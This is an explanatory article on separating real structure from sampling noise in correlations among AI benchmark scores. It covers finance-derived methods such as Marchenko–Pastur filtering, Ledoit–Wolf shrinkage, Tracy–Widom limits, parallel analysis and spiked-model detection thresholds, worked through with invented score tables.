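# Separating signal from noise in correlations among AI benchmarks with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and Marchenko–Pastur filtering

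## Benchmark tables, correlations and sampling noise

Developers and outside testers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Many analysts take such correlations as evidence that models differ mainly in one general capability. However, the correlations come from few models, often fewer than there are benchmarks, so they are imprecise and part of any pattern in them is due to chance.

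Researchers who study stock returns had the same problem and developed two methods that also apply, at least in form, to benchmarks. Marchenko–Pastur filtering uses a result from random matrix theory to identify the patterns that chance alone could produce, and removes them. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage moves all the estimated correlations part of the way towards a simpler pattern.

### From scores to correlations

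The raw material is a score table, with one row for each of n models and one column for each of p benchmarks. Here is an invented one with n = 5 and p = 3:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 58 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 32 |
| D | 62 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 74 | 60 | 56 |

To correlate two columns, an analyst first standardises each one: subtract the column's mean from every score and divide by the column's standard deviation, so that the column has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation r is then the sum, over models, of the products of the two standardised scores, divided by n − 1. It runs from −1 to 1. In this table mathematics and science correlate at 0.80, and coding correlates at 0.61 with each of them. (A rank correlation, which Epoch AI uses, applies the same arithmetic to the models' rank order in place of their scores.)

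If Z is the whole standardised table, the matrix R = ZᵀZ/(n − 1) contains every correlation. R is a symmetric p × p matrix with ones on the diagonal, so it holds p(p − 1)/2 different correlations. Three benchmarks give 3 correlations, and forty give 780.

The 780 numbers are too many to take in by eye, so they are usually summarised with principal component analysis. In the three-column table above, this means replacing the columns with one composite score that spreads the models out as far as possible. The composite is a weighted sum of the standardised scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights that give it the largest variance form the first eigenvector of R, and that variance is the first eigenvalue. For this table the weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54, and the eigenvalue is 2.35. The second composite has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the first.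 Its weights are 0.38, 0.38 and −0.84, so it contrasts mathematics and science with coding, and its eigenvalue is 0.45. The third contrasts mathematics with science and has an eigenvalue of 0.20. These composites are the principal components, which *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. Each eigenvector v and its eigenvalue λ satisfy Rv = λv.

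Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to p. The first component of the invented table therefore accounts for 2.35/3, or 78%, of the variance. If the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1.

A general factor is a single component on which all benchmarks have positive weights and which carries much of their shared variance. Real tables contain very strong general factors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and science, and found a first eigenvalue of 4.50 out of a possible 5, with nearly equal weights on all five. If all the correlations in a matrix are positive, the weights of its first eigenvector must have the same sign, so the positive weights are not a finding separate from the positive correlations.

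The term describes a statistical pattern and leaves its cause open. Psychologists have argued over the cause since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively and proposed that a general intelligence, g, lay behind them. Krakauer distinguishes g as a regularity in test scores from g as a thing in the head that produces the regularity, and one can accept the first and deny the second. In AI models, the pattern could have several mundane causes. The models train on overlapping text from the internet, and later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in one large set of results appears to be a proxy for model size.

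### Sampling noise

"Noise" in a benchmark correlation can mean three things, which have different remedies. Sampling noise, which the methods from finance address, comes from chance in which models are in the table. If the laboratories had released a different fifty models built by the same methods, every correlation would have been somewhat different, even if each model had been measured perfectly. This account treats the models as a sample from a population with fixed true correlations. For AI models the population is an idealisation, because no list exists of the models that developers might have built. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, a review by physicists working in finance, concede that in their own subject, too, the true matrix "might not even be well defined".

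The standard error of a correlation, which is the typical distance between the sample value and the true one, is about (1 − r²)/√n. In a simulation study of ten such formulas, Gnambs (2023), in *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation*, found that all of them work well from about 40 observations upwards. For general use Gnambs recommends a version with √(n − 3) in the denominator, which makes a large difference in very small samples. For a correlation of 0.5 the two versions give:

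| Number of models | (1 − r²)/√n | (1 − r²)/√(n − 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With five models, a correlation of 0.5 is close to worthless as evidence. Some pairs of benchmarks behind Epoch AI's median have only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that its individual estimates rest on few observations. Fifty models are much safer for one pair of benchmarks chosen in advance, but an analyst with forty benchmarks looks at 780 pairs. If every true correlation were exactly 0.5, about 95% of the sample correlations from fifty models would fall between 0.26 and 0.68, and about 39 pairs would, on average, fall outside that range. An analyst who saw a correlation of 0.72 between mathematics and coding and 0.22 between mathematics and translation could easily come up with an explanation for the difference, when it would be only sampling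 noise.

Errors in the 780 correlations are also not independent, because each benchmark appears in 39 of them and all of them are computed from the same fifty models. Shared errors can produce what looks like a cluster of related benchmarks. Principal component analysis readily picks up such clusters because it finds the directions of largest variance, whether that variance comes from real structure or sampling noise.

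### Measurement error

Each benchmark score is an estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits its error into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and data noise arises because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the equally good ones it could have used. Together they give a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/N) for a model with true accuracy a on N questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

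Only part of that error affects correlations. If a benchmark happens to have unusually hard questions, every model's score drops, but subtracting the column mean removes any drop common to all the models. The remaining error changes the models' positions relative to each other. By Wang's figures for HumanEval, it is closer to 3 points per model than 4.

This noise systematically pulls correlations towards zero, and the effect is larger when the models are closer in ability. Suppose two benchmarks' error-free scores correlate at 0.8, and each benchmark has a standard error of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation falls to about 0.73. If the models are close rivals with a standard deviation of 3 points, it falls to 0.40. Adding questions moves the expected correlation back towards 0.8, but adding models does not. Averaging over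 repeated runs also helps, to the extent that the error comes from prediction noise. Psychologists also correct for the effect statistically. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, an experiment with ratings of videos, divides the observed correlation by the highest value it could reach given the error in the ratings. Benchmark analysts could do the same if testers published repeated runs more often.

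### Artefacts of collection

The remaining kind of noise arises when two scores in the same column come from different procedures, and it is not random in either sense. The largest known effect comes from the harness (also "scaffold"), the software that gives a model its task and tools and determines when it has finished. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with a standard harness and 55.4% with its developer's own. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moves scores on the related SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

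How much this matters varies between benchmarks. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness was below one point, while the models' means spanned 27 points. Epoch AI found that most developers' own figures for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, agree closely with independent runs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic estimates in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They define reliability as the squared correlation between the observed score and the score averaged over all the conditions one wants to ignore. Across 22 agent benchmarks, the reliability of a ranking of fixed pairs of model and harness lies between 0.94 and 0.99. For a ranking of the models themselves it lies between 0.15 and 0.84, so a table that ranks the pairs well may still rank the models poorly. Even adding unlimited tasks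 would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10.

In small tests, artefacts and measurement error are hard to tell apart. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score on fifteen customer-service tasks by 0.267, or four tasks. But an identical rerun of another model raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

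Anyone who compiles a score table has to choose which scores to keep. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026) compiled one of the largest public tables, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Where sources disagreed, they gave the developer's release announcement the highest priority and public leaderboards the lowest. They kept one setting per model, usually the one the developer put forward. Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score across settings when it builds its capability index. Both rules are reasonable, but they will give slightly different correlations.

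Unlike measurement error, an artefact can raise a correlation as well as lower it. A harness that helps one model on one benchmark obscures the pattern of correlations. A developer that tunes its setup for every benchmark raises its model's scores across the whole table, which adds to the apparent general factor. The methods from finance don't correct for this, because they test only whether a pattern is larger than the chance selection of models could produce. A consistent artefact would sit above the noise edge, the limit of what chance produces, and count as signal.

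### The same problem in finance

An investor who wants a low-risk mix of stocks needs to know which of them rise and fall together, and estimates this from past daily returns. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues point out that N stocks have N(N − 1)/2 correlations, all estimated from just N series of T days, so the resulting matrix is largely random unless T is very large compared with N. They used data on 406 American stocks over 1,309 days. The first eigenvector weighted all the stocks roughly equally, so it represented the market as a whole, much as a general factor is roughly the average over all benchmarks.

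Models in a score table correspond to trading days in finance, as the observations, and benchmarks correspond to stocks, as the variables. The noise depends on the dimension ratio q, which is N/T in finance and p/n, the number of benchmarks per model, for a score table. A complete table holds about 2/q scores for each correlation to be estimated. Laloux and colleagues had q = 0.31, and so between six and seven returns per correlation. Bun and colleagues give 500 stocks and ten years of daily data, or q = 0.2, as typical. Benchmark tables often have much less data per correlation. The table compiled by Zeng and Papailiopoulos has q = 1.58, and only 23% of its cells are filled, so it holds 2,604 scores for 8,778 correlations.

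The mathematics covers both the smallest and largest eigenvalues, but investors care most about the smallest, because the least risky portfolios lie in those directions. The debate about general capability depends more on the largest eigenvalue and on whether a second or third one is real rather than noise.

A more serious difference is that one market provides many trading days, with more to come, while models are few and developers build them from each other. They fine-tune a released model, distil a large one into a small one, or train the next version by nearly the same recipe. Fifty models may therefore provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Later sections consider whether the methods still work under these conditions.

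### An example with forty benchmarks and fifty models

One artificial case will serve for all the calculations that follow. It has p = 40 benchmarks and n = 50 models, so q = 0.8, and the true correlation between any two benchmarks is exactly 0.5. Such data are easy to generate. Give each model i a general level gᵢ, and for each benchmark j add a separate deviation eᵢⱼ:

score = √0.5 · gᵢ + √0.5 · eᵢⱼ

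where all the g's and e's are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variance of every benchmark then comes from the general level, and two benchmarks have nothing else in common.

Each row of the true correlation matrix contains a single 1 and thirty-nine entries of 0.5, so weighting all forty benchmarks equally gives the first eigenvalue, 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. Weights that sum to zero, such as one benchmark against another, cancel the general factor and give an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. There are thirty-nine independent directions of this kind, so this eigenvalue occurs thirty-nine times. The eigenvalues sum to 20.5 + 19.5 = 40, the number of benchmarks, and the general factor accounts for 51% of the variance. Because the other thirty-nine eigenvalues are equal, none of their directions explains more variance than another. If a sample from this population seems to show a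 second factor, such as coding against mathematics, it is due to sampling noise.

The example makes two simplifications. First, it treats the variance of each benchmark as known, which avoids dividing the columns by standard deviations estimated from the sample. With fifty models, those estimates are typically off by about 10%. This keeps the formulas in their textbook form, but the entries of the sample matrix scatter more than ordinary correlations do, with a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.11. Second, it assumes the data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, whereas real benchmark scores must lie between 0 and 100%.

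## The Marchenko–Pastur law and the eigenvalue cut-off

In a sample of fifty models from the artificial population, the estimates of the thirty-nine equal eigenvalues will differ, and the largest could be mistaken for a second factor. To judge whether such a factor is real, an analyst needs to know how far sampling noise can spread eigenvalues that are equal in the population.

### How noise spreads the eigenvalues

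If two benchmarks have a true correlation of zero, both true eigenvalues are 1. With fifty models, the sample correlation r is typically about 0.14 above or below zero. A two-by-two correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1 + |r| and 1 − |r|, so an error in either direction spreads the eigenvalues apart, in this case to about 1.14 and 0.86.

More benchmarks make this worse. In any correlation matrix, the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by p. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, each of these squared entries averages about 1/n and each row has p − 1 of them, so the average squared distance is about (p − 1)/n, or roughly q. For forty benchmarks and fifty models, the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about 0.9 around a true value of 1. Adding models makes each correlation more precise, but the eigenvalues stay just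 as spread out if the number of benchmarks grows in proportion.

In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the whole distribution. Their law assumes that every score in the table is independent of every other, both across benchmarks and across models, and that all scores have mean 0 and the same variance σ². If n and p then grow without limit while p/n stays at q, the eigenvalues follow the density

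f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqσ²λ)

between the two edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²

with no eigenvalues outside them. (If q is above 1, some eigenvalues are also exactly zero.) The upper edge λ₊ is the noise edge. The scores need not follow a bell curve, although very heavy tails break the law. It also holds for correlation matrices, with σ² = 1.

For forty uncorrelated benchmarks, the edges are:

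| Models | q | Lower edge | Upper edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 3.59 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

With fifty models, a component can carry 9% of the total variance (3.59/40), more than three times the average share, by chance alone.

### The law applied to stocks

Laloux and colleagues used the law as a null model for the returns of 406 American stocks over 1,309 days. If the returns were uncorrelated, the eigenvalues would lie between 0.20 and 2.42. The largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the market as a whole, was about 61, or 25 times the upper edge, so the returns were clearly not pure noise.

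A more plausible null model treats the market as real and everything else as noise. The market accounted for about 15% of the variance, which leaves σ² = 0.85 and lowers the edge to about 2.06. Several eigenvalues were still above it. If these are also real, the noise accounts for even less of the variance, so Laloux and colleagues fitted σ² as a free parameter. The best fit was σ² = 0.74, with an edge of about 1.79. The law then described 94% of the eigenvalues well, and the other 6%, about two dozen, were substantially above the edge. By this estimate, those 6% contained all the information and accounted for 26% of the variance. Other markets, including Paris, gave very similar results.

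Fitting σ² to the data weakens this as a test, because a free parameter makes a good fit easier to get. But Laloux and colleagues also ran a check that has no free parameters. If a direction is pure noise, the weights in its eigenvector should look like random draws from a bell curve. This was true of five eigenvectors from well inside the bulk, but not of the market eigenvector. This check would have much less power for benchmarks, because an eigenvector of a forty-benchmark table has only forty weights.

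### Recomputing the edge after removing a factor

The eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so a large factor leaves less of it for the noise. In the example with forty benchmarks and fifty models, the first sample eigenvalue averages about 20.9 (slightly above the true 20.5, because noise inflates it), which leaves about 19.1 for the other thirty-nine. The edge of 3.59 is calculated as if noise accounted for the full 40, so comparing the remaining eigenvalues with it makes the test much too strict.

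Akama and Husnaqilati (2022) proved in *A dichotomous behavior of Guttman-Kaiser criterion from equi-correlated normal population* that when all benchmarks have the same true correlation ρ, the bulk of the eigenvalues follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with σ² = 1 − ρ, so this is the right law for comparison. They write the score table as the sum of two tables, one with each model's general level and one with the separate deviations. Every column of the first table is the same, so it has rank one, and removing it changes the proportion of eigenvalues below any given value by at most 1/p, which becomes negligible as p grows. The second table is independent noise with variance 1 − ρ.

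In the example ρ = 0.5, so the corrected edge is 0.5 × 3.59, or about 1.79. It matches the fitted edge for the stocks only by coincidence. Suppose that a table of this shape has a second eigenvalue of 2.5, with an eigenvector that contrasts coding with mathematics. This eigenvalue is above the corrected edge and so counts as signal, but an analyst who forgot the correction would dismiss it as noise because it is below 3.59. Forgetting the correction therefore biases an analyst towards finding only one general factor.

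With real data, ρ is unknown. *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (Akama, 2022) proves that the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, divided by p converges to ρ. This justifies estimating 1 − ρ as 1 − λ₁/p, as Laloux and colleagues did to get 0.85. In the example, this estimate is 0.48, which gives an edge of 1.71. Averaging the remaining thirty-nine eigenvalues instead gives 0.49 and an edge of 1.76, which is closer to the true value.

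The correction can go wrong in two ways. Removing a second factor lowers the edge again for the third, so mistaking one noise component for signal makes it easier to mistake another. The simple formula also assumes that the general factor leaves every benchmark with the same amount of variance. If it left half the benchmarks with 0.25 and the other half with 0.75, the average would still be 0.5, but a generalised version of the law puts the edge at about 2.12. Real tables break the equal-variance assumption because some benchmarks follow the general factor much more closely than others.

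### Why a cut-off of 1 is too low

Many analysts use a simpler rule, the Guttman–Kaiser criterion, and keep every component whose eigenvalue is above 1. The rationale is that a component should explain more variance than a single benchmark does. This rule is the default in the statistical packages SPSS and SAS, but it ignores sampling noise, which puts some eigenvalues above 1 even when the true correlations among the benchmarks are all zero.

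The formulas of Akama and Husnaqilati imply that an analyst who applies the rule to forty uncorrelated benchmarks and fifty models would keep about 16 components, all of them noise. In the example with a true correlation of 0.5, the formulas imply that the analyst would keep the general factor and about six noise components. The analyst would then probably try to name all seven.

More models help here by lowering the noise edge. With forty benchmarks that all correlate at 0.5, the edge falls below 1 at about 230 models, and the rule then starts to err in the other direction. With several thousand models the edge is close to 0.5, so the rule would discard a real second factor with an eigenvalue of 0.9. No fixed cut-off can be right for all table sizes, because the noise edge depends on q and on how much variance the real factors take.

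### Clipping

The noise edge also gives a way to clean the correlation matrix. Bun and colleagues describe the recipe, which they credit to a later paper by Laloux's group:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the sample correlation matrix.
2. Compute the noise edge, corrected for large factors.
3. Keep every eigenvalue above the edge.
4. Replace all the others by their average, so that the total stays the same.
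5. Rebuild the matrix from the new eigenvalues and the old eigenvectors.

In the example, an average sample has one eigenvalue above the edge, at about 20.9. The other thirty-nine range from almost 0 to about 1.7, and clipping sets them all to (40 − 20.9)/39, or about 0.49, close to their true value of 0.5. This correction is the main benefit for an investor, because the raw matrix contains directions that appear to have almost no risk.

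The benefit for the correlations themselves is smaller. After rebuilding the matrix, an analyst would normally rescale it so that the diagonal entries are 1 again. In a single sample, the 780 ordinary correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.09. By a first-order calculation, clipping and rescaling reduce this to about 0.05. The remaining scatter comes from the first eigenvector. Its weights should all be equal, but sampling noise makes them uneven, and clipping does not change the eigenvectors.

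Clipping also leaves the large eigenvalues unchanged, which Bun and colleagues consider a flaw. The best value for a large eigenvalue is about 2q lower than the observed one, in units of the noise variance. In the example, the shift is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, from 20.9 to 20.1. Half of the shift corrects for the inflation of the eigenvalue and half for the error in the eigenvector. This adjustment hardly matters for such a large factor. Clipping does more harm to real but weak factors. If their eigenvalues fall below the edge, clipping replaces them with the same average as the noise eigenvalues, and the factors are lost. The section on shrinkage covers how the two methods compare in portfolio tests.

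### Blurred edges in small tables

The edges are sharp only for infinitely large tables. In a table of fifty models, the largest noise eigenvalue varies from sample to sample and sometimes exceeds λ₊. Its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution. El Karoui, in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, credits Johnstone (2001) with showing this for tables of pure noise.

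To use it, one needs a centre and a scale for the largest eigenvalue. A paper from genetics, *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, gives Johnstone's formulas:

centre = (√(n − 1) + √p)²/n

scale = (√(n − 1) + √p)/n × (1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3)

For forty uncorrelated benchmarks and fifty models, the centre is 3.55 and the scale is 0.18. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue* (2008) gives the percentiles of the distribution. The median is 1.27 scale units below the centre, the 95% point is 0.98 units above it and the 99% point is 2.02 units above it. The largest noise eigenvalue is therefore typically about 3.32, somewhat below the nominal edge of 3.59. It exceeds that edge in about 13% of samples, 3.73 in 5% and 3.91 in 1%.

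Once the general factor is removed, the noise variance in the example is 0.5 and all these figures halve. The 95% limit is then about 1.86, compared with the nominal edge of 1.79. A second eigenvalue of 2.5 is well above both, but one of 1.82 would be weak evidence. The edge is sharper in bigger tables. With 400 benchmarks and 500 models, the scale would be about 0.04 for a noise variance of 1.

The Tracy–Widom limits are derived for infinitely large tables, but they also work for small ones. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, showed that well-chosen constants for the centre and scale make the error shrink faster as the table grows. In Ma's simulations, these constants cut the relative error at the usual significance levels by more than half, even when the table's smaller dimension was only 2. The small size of a benchmark table is therefore less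 of a problem than a lack of independence among its models.

### Parallel analysis

Analysts can avoid the formulas by simulating the noise, a method called parallel analysis that the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, two years before Marchenko and Pastur published their law. An analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same numbers of models and benchmarks as the real table, and computes the eigenvalues of each. Starting with the largest, the analyst compares each real eigenvalue with the random eigenvalues of the same rank, and stops at the first one that doesn't exceed the threshold. Horn used the average of the random eigenvalues as the threshold. Analysts now often use the 95th percentile, and *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, a simulation study, tried both.

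A popular variant shuffles the real data instead of generating random numbers. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the procedure. The analyst shuffles each column of the score table separately, so one model's mathematics score ends up next to another's coding score. This destroys the correlations but keeps each benchmark's scores, including any skew or ceiling. By default the analyst does this 19 times and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in all 19 shuffled tables. If the real table were also noise, its first eigenvalue would be the largest of the 20 one time in 20, so the test has a false-positive rate of 5%.

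In a 1986 comparison that Dobriban and Owen cite, parallel analysis was the one consistently accurate method of the five tested, and about 65% of its errors were overestimates of the number of factors. But the comparison used small simulated data sets, and parallel analysis can underestimate the number of factors when one factor dominates.

The reason is the same as for the uncorrected edge. Shuffling a column destroys its correlations but leaves its variance at 1, so the general factor's variance is counted as noise. In the example, the second eigenvalue of a shuffled table is about 3.0, so a real second eigenvalue of 2.5 would fail the test even though it is far above the correct edge of 1.79. Dobriban coined the term "shadowing" for this and, in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), proved that in certain large factor models, shuffling reliably finds the large components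 but misses the smaller ones. In simulations in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), when one of two real factors was much stronger than the other, both versions of parallel analysis found only the strong one, while the competing methods found both.

Shadowing should be worst in data like benchmark tables, which have very strong general factors. Dobriban and Owen give the overall ability of students in educational testing as a typical "giant factor". They propose to estimate the factor, subtract it from the data and test what is left. They also calculate the edge directly from the column variances instead of shuffling, which handles benchmarks with unequal noise. In their simulations, subtraction reduced shadowing but made the number of factors more variable, and they believe it kept too many factors on a real genetic data set. They therefore recommend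 a stricter threshold. However, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (October 2026) reports that shadowing still affects the improved versions.

For a benchmark table, it is sensible to subtract the general factor first and then run parallel analysis on the residuals. If ordinary parallel analysis finds only one factor, that is weak evidence that no others exist.

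### Can the bulk contain real structure?

*The fine structure of spectral properties for random correlation matrices* (Livan, Alfarano and Scalas, 2011) disputes the assumption, made in all of the above, that the bulk is noise. The study examined 396 stocks from the S&P 500 over 3,400 days and 243 from the British FTSE 350 over 1,423 days. With q set to its actual value and σ² to 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the bulk very poorly. It fitted reasonably well only when both parameters were allowed to vary, and the fitted q then no longer matched the actual dimensions of the data. Bun and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with q.

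Livan and colleagues then showed by simulation that a Marchenko–Pastur curve can closely fit a bulk that contains real structure. They generated returns for 500 stocks over 2,000 days. One hundred stocks correlated with each other at 0.30, and the other 400 were independent. The true correlation matrix therefore has one large eigenvalue, 99 eigenvalues of 0.7 and 400 of 1. In the simulated samples, the eigenvalues from the two smaller-valued groups merged into a single hump, and a Marchenko–Pastur curve with q = 0.26 instead of the true 0.25 fitted it almost perfectly. A formal test rejected the curve, but only because it used the eigenvalues of 100 simulated samples, and someone with one sample would have concluded that the bulk was noise.

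Livan and colleagues also found such structure in real returns. From the S&P 500 they picked seven energy companies with an average correlation of 0.71, and 33 stocks that correlated only weakly with them or with each other. The eigenvalues split into two groups. The 33 stocks still did not fit the theoretical curve, but the fit became quite good when the researchers shuffled those stocks' returns to destroy any remaining correlations. So the misfit came from real correlations too weak to stand out. Because the stocks were chosen deliberately, the result shows that a bulk can contain structure, but not how much of a typical bulk is structure.

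Part of the objection can be answered. The variance σ² need not be a free parameter, since Akama's theorem ties it to the first eigenvalue when one factor dominates. In the simulation with 500 stocks, the cluster is easy to detect because its main eigenvalue is 100 × 0.30 + 0.70 = 30.7, well above the noise edge of 2.25. The structure hidden in the bulk is a by-product of this cluster, which the cut-off already detects.

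The rest of the objection is valid, but it is a bigger problem for clipping than for using the cut-off as a test. An eigenvalue well above a correctly computed edge is too large to be sampling noise, whatever the bulk contains. An eigenvalue below the edge could be noise or a weak real factor, and the law can't be used to distinguish the two. Clipping treats all eigenvalues below the edge as noise and gives them the same value, which is right only if the bulk has no structure. Finding one eigenvalue above the edge in benchmark data therefore shows that there is a general factor, but does not rule out narrower abilities.

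## How strong a shared factor must be to be detected

The noise edge is a limit for sample eigenvalues. An analyst who finds only one factor also needs to know how large a factor must be in the population for its sample eigenvalue to rise above that edge, because a second factor of plausible size may have been too weak to detect.

### The spiked model

Statisticians study this question with the spiked model, in which a few true eigenvalues (the spikes) are larger than the rest, which are all equal (the background). The name comes from Johnstone's 2001 paper. The artificial population with forty benchmarks is a spiked model, with one spike of 20.5 and a background of 0.5. The formulas are simplest when the background is 1. For any other background, we divide all the eigenvalues by it first and multiply by it again at the end.

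With a background of 1, a true eigenvalue μ produces a separate sample eigenvalue only if

μ > 1 + √q

If μ is at or below this threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue settles at the noise edge, (1 + √q)², as it would without the factor. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, credits Baik and Silverstein with proving a more general case that does not require Gaussian factors. For q = 0.8 the threshold is 1.89, so a factor can have nearly twice the variance of any background direction and still produce no eigenvalue above the edge.

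Above the threshold, the sample eigenvalue approaches

λ = μ + qμ/(μ − 1)

The second term is an upward bias, or inflation, that arises because principal component analysis picks the direction with the largest variance in the sample. In any one sample, the factor has small chance covariances with the p − 1 background directions, each with a variance of about μ/n. Tilting the weights slightly towards one of these directions increases the sample variance by roughly the squared covariance divided by the gap μ − 1. Over all the background directions, these increases add up to about (p/n) × μ/(μ − 1), which is the second term. Nadler points out that this approximation follows from a formula Lawley published in 1956, long before anyone applied random matrix theory to the problem.

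The weights tilt further as μ gets closer to the background. At μ = 1 + √q the formula gives (1 + √q)², so the factor's eigenvalue merges with the bulk there.

The tilt also makes the estimated weights wrong. The usual measure of the damage is the squared overlap: multiply the true and estimated weights benchmark by benchmark, add up the products and square the sum. It is 1 if the two sets of weights are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Above the threshold it approaches

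(1 − q/(μ − 1)²) / (1 + q/(μ − 1))

and below the threshold it is 0. Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*, proved that both formulas also hold for correlation matrices, in which the analyst has divided each column by its own sample standard deviation. For q = 0.8 and a background of 1, the formulas give:

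| True eigenvalue | Sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3.59 (the edge) | 0 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 3.83 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4.20 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10.89 | 0.91 |

The inflation is proportionally largest for weak factors. A true eigenvalue of 3 is 50% larger than a true eigenvalue of 2, but its sample eigenvalue is only about 17% larger.

The eigenvalue formula also gives an estimate of a factor's true eigenvalue from the observed one. Dividing the second eigenvalue from the previous section, 2.5, by the background of 0.5 gives 5.0, which corresponds to a true value of about 3.9, or 2.0 on the original scale. Such a factor would be real, but the squared overlap between its estimated and true directions would be only about 0.71. The other 29% of the squared weights would lie in directions unrelated to the factor, so an analyst should not read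 much into the exact weight of any one benchmark.

Components inside the bulk match the true eigenvectors much less closely. Bun and colleagues show that the squared overlap between a bulk eigenvector and any single true eigenvector is typically only of order 1/p. The weights of these components are therefore useless for naming abilities, even if the bulk contains real structure.

The threshold is sharp only for infinitely large tables. Nadler shows that in a finite table the estimated weights can still suddenly lose their relation to the true ones, but at a point that varies from sample to sample. This happens when the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the factor's eigenvalue, because the first component then points in a random direction. For a table of forty benchmarks and fifty models, the threshold is best treated as the middle of a range of factor strengths in which detection is uncertain.

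### Why a strong first factor is easy to detect

If all p benchmarks have the same true correlation ρ, the first true eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)ρ. For small ρ the background is close to 1, so the factor is detectable if (p − 1)ρ exceeds √q, or

ρ > √q/(p − 1)

For forty benchmarks and fifty models, the threshold for ρ is 0.894/39, or about 0.023. Akama puts the transition at pρ = √q, which gives 0.022, a negligible difference.

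This correlation is too small to see in any single pair of benchmarks. With fifty models, the standard error of a single correlation near zero is about 0.14, six times as large. The factor is detectable because it affects all 780 pairs in the same direction. Even with five models (q = 8), the formula gives a threshold of only about 0.07, although the theory is less reliable for a table that small.

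A true correlation of 0.5 is more than twenty times the threshold. In the example, μ = 20.5/0.5 = 41 after rescaling, and the formula gives a sample eigenvalue of 41.8, or 20.9 on the original scale. The squared overlap is 0.98, so the estimated weights are typically off by about 0.02, compared with true weights that are all 0.158.

The bias of 0.4 is small compared with the eigenvalue's random error. With the variances of the benchmarks treated as known, as in the example, the standard deviation of the first eigenvalue across samples is about 4.1. In an ordinary correlation matrix it is only about half that. Applied to equal correlations, the variance formula of Morales-Jimenez and colleagues gives approximately

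μ(1 − ρ)√(2/n)

where μ is now on the original scale. This is 20.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 2.0.

Most of this error comes from which fifty models are in the table. The correlations all rise if the models' general levels happen to be widely spread, and fall if they are close together. In a typical sample the average correlation shifts by about 0.05, which moves the first eigenvalue by about 40 × 0.05 = 2. Standardising the columns reduces the error because it fixes the total variance at 40, so a wide spread of general levels can raise the first eigenvalue only by lowering the others. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, standardising reduces the error whenever the correlations and the factor's weights are all non-negative, as they would be for a general factor.

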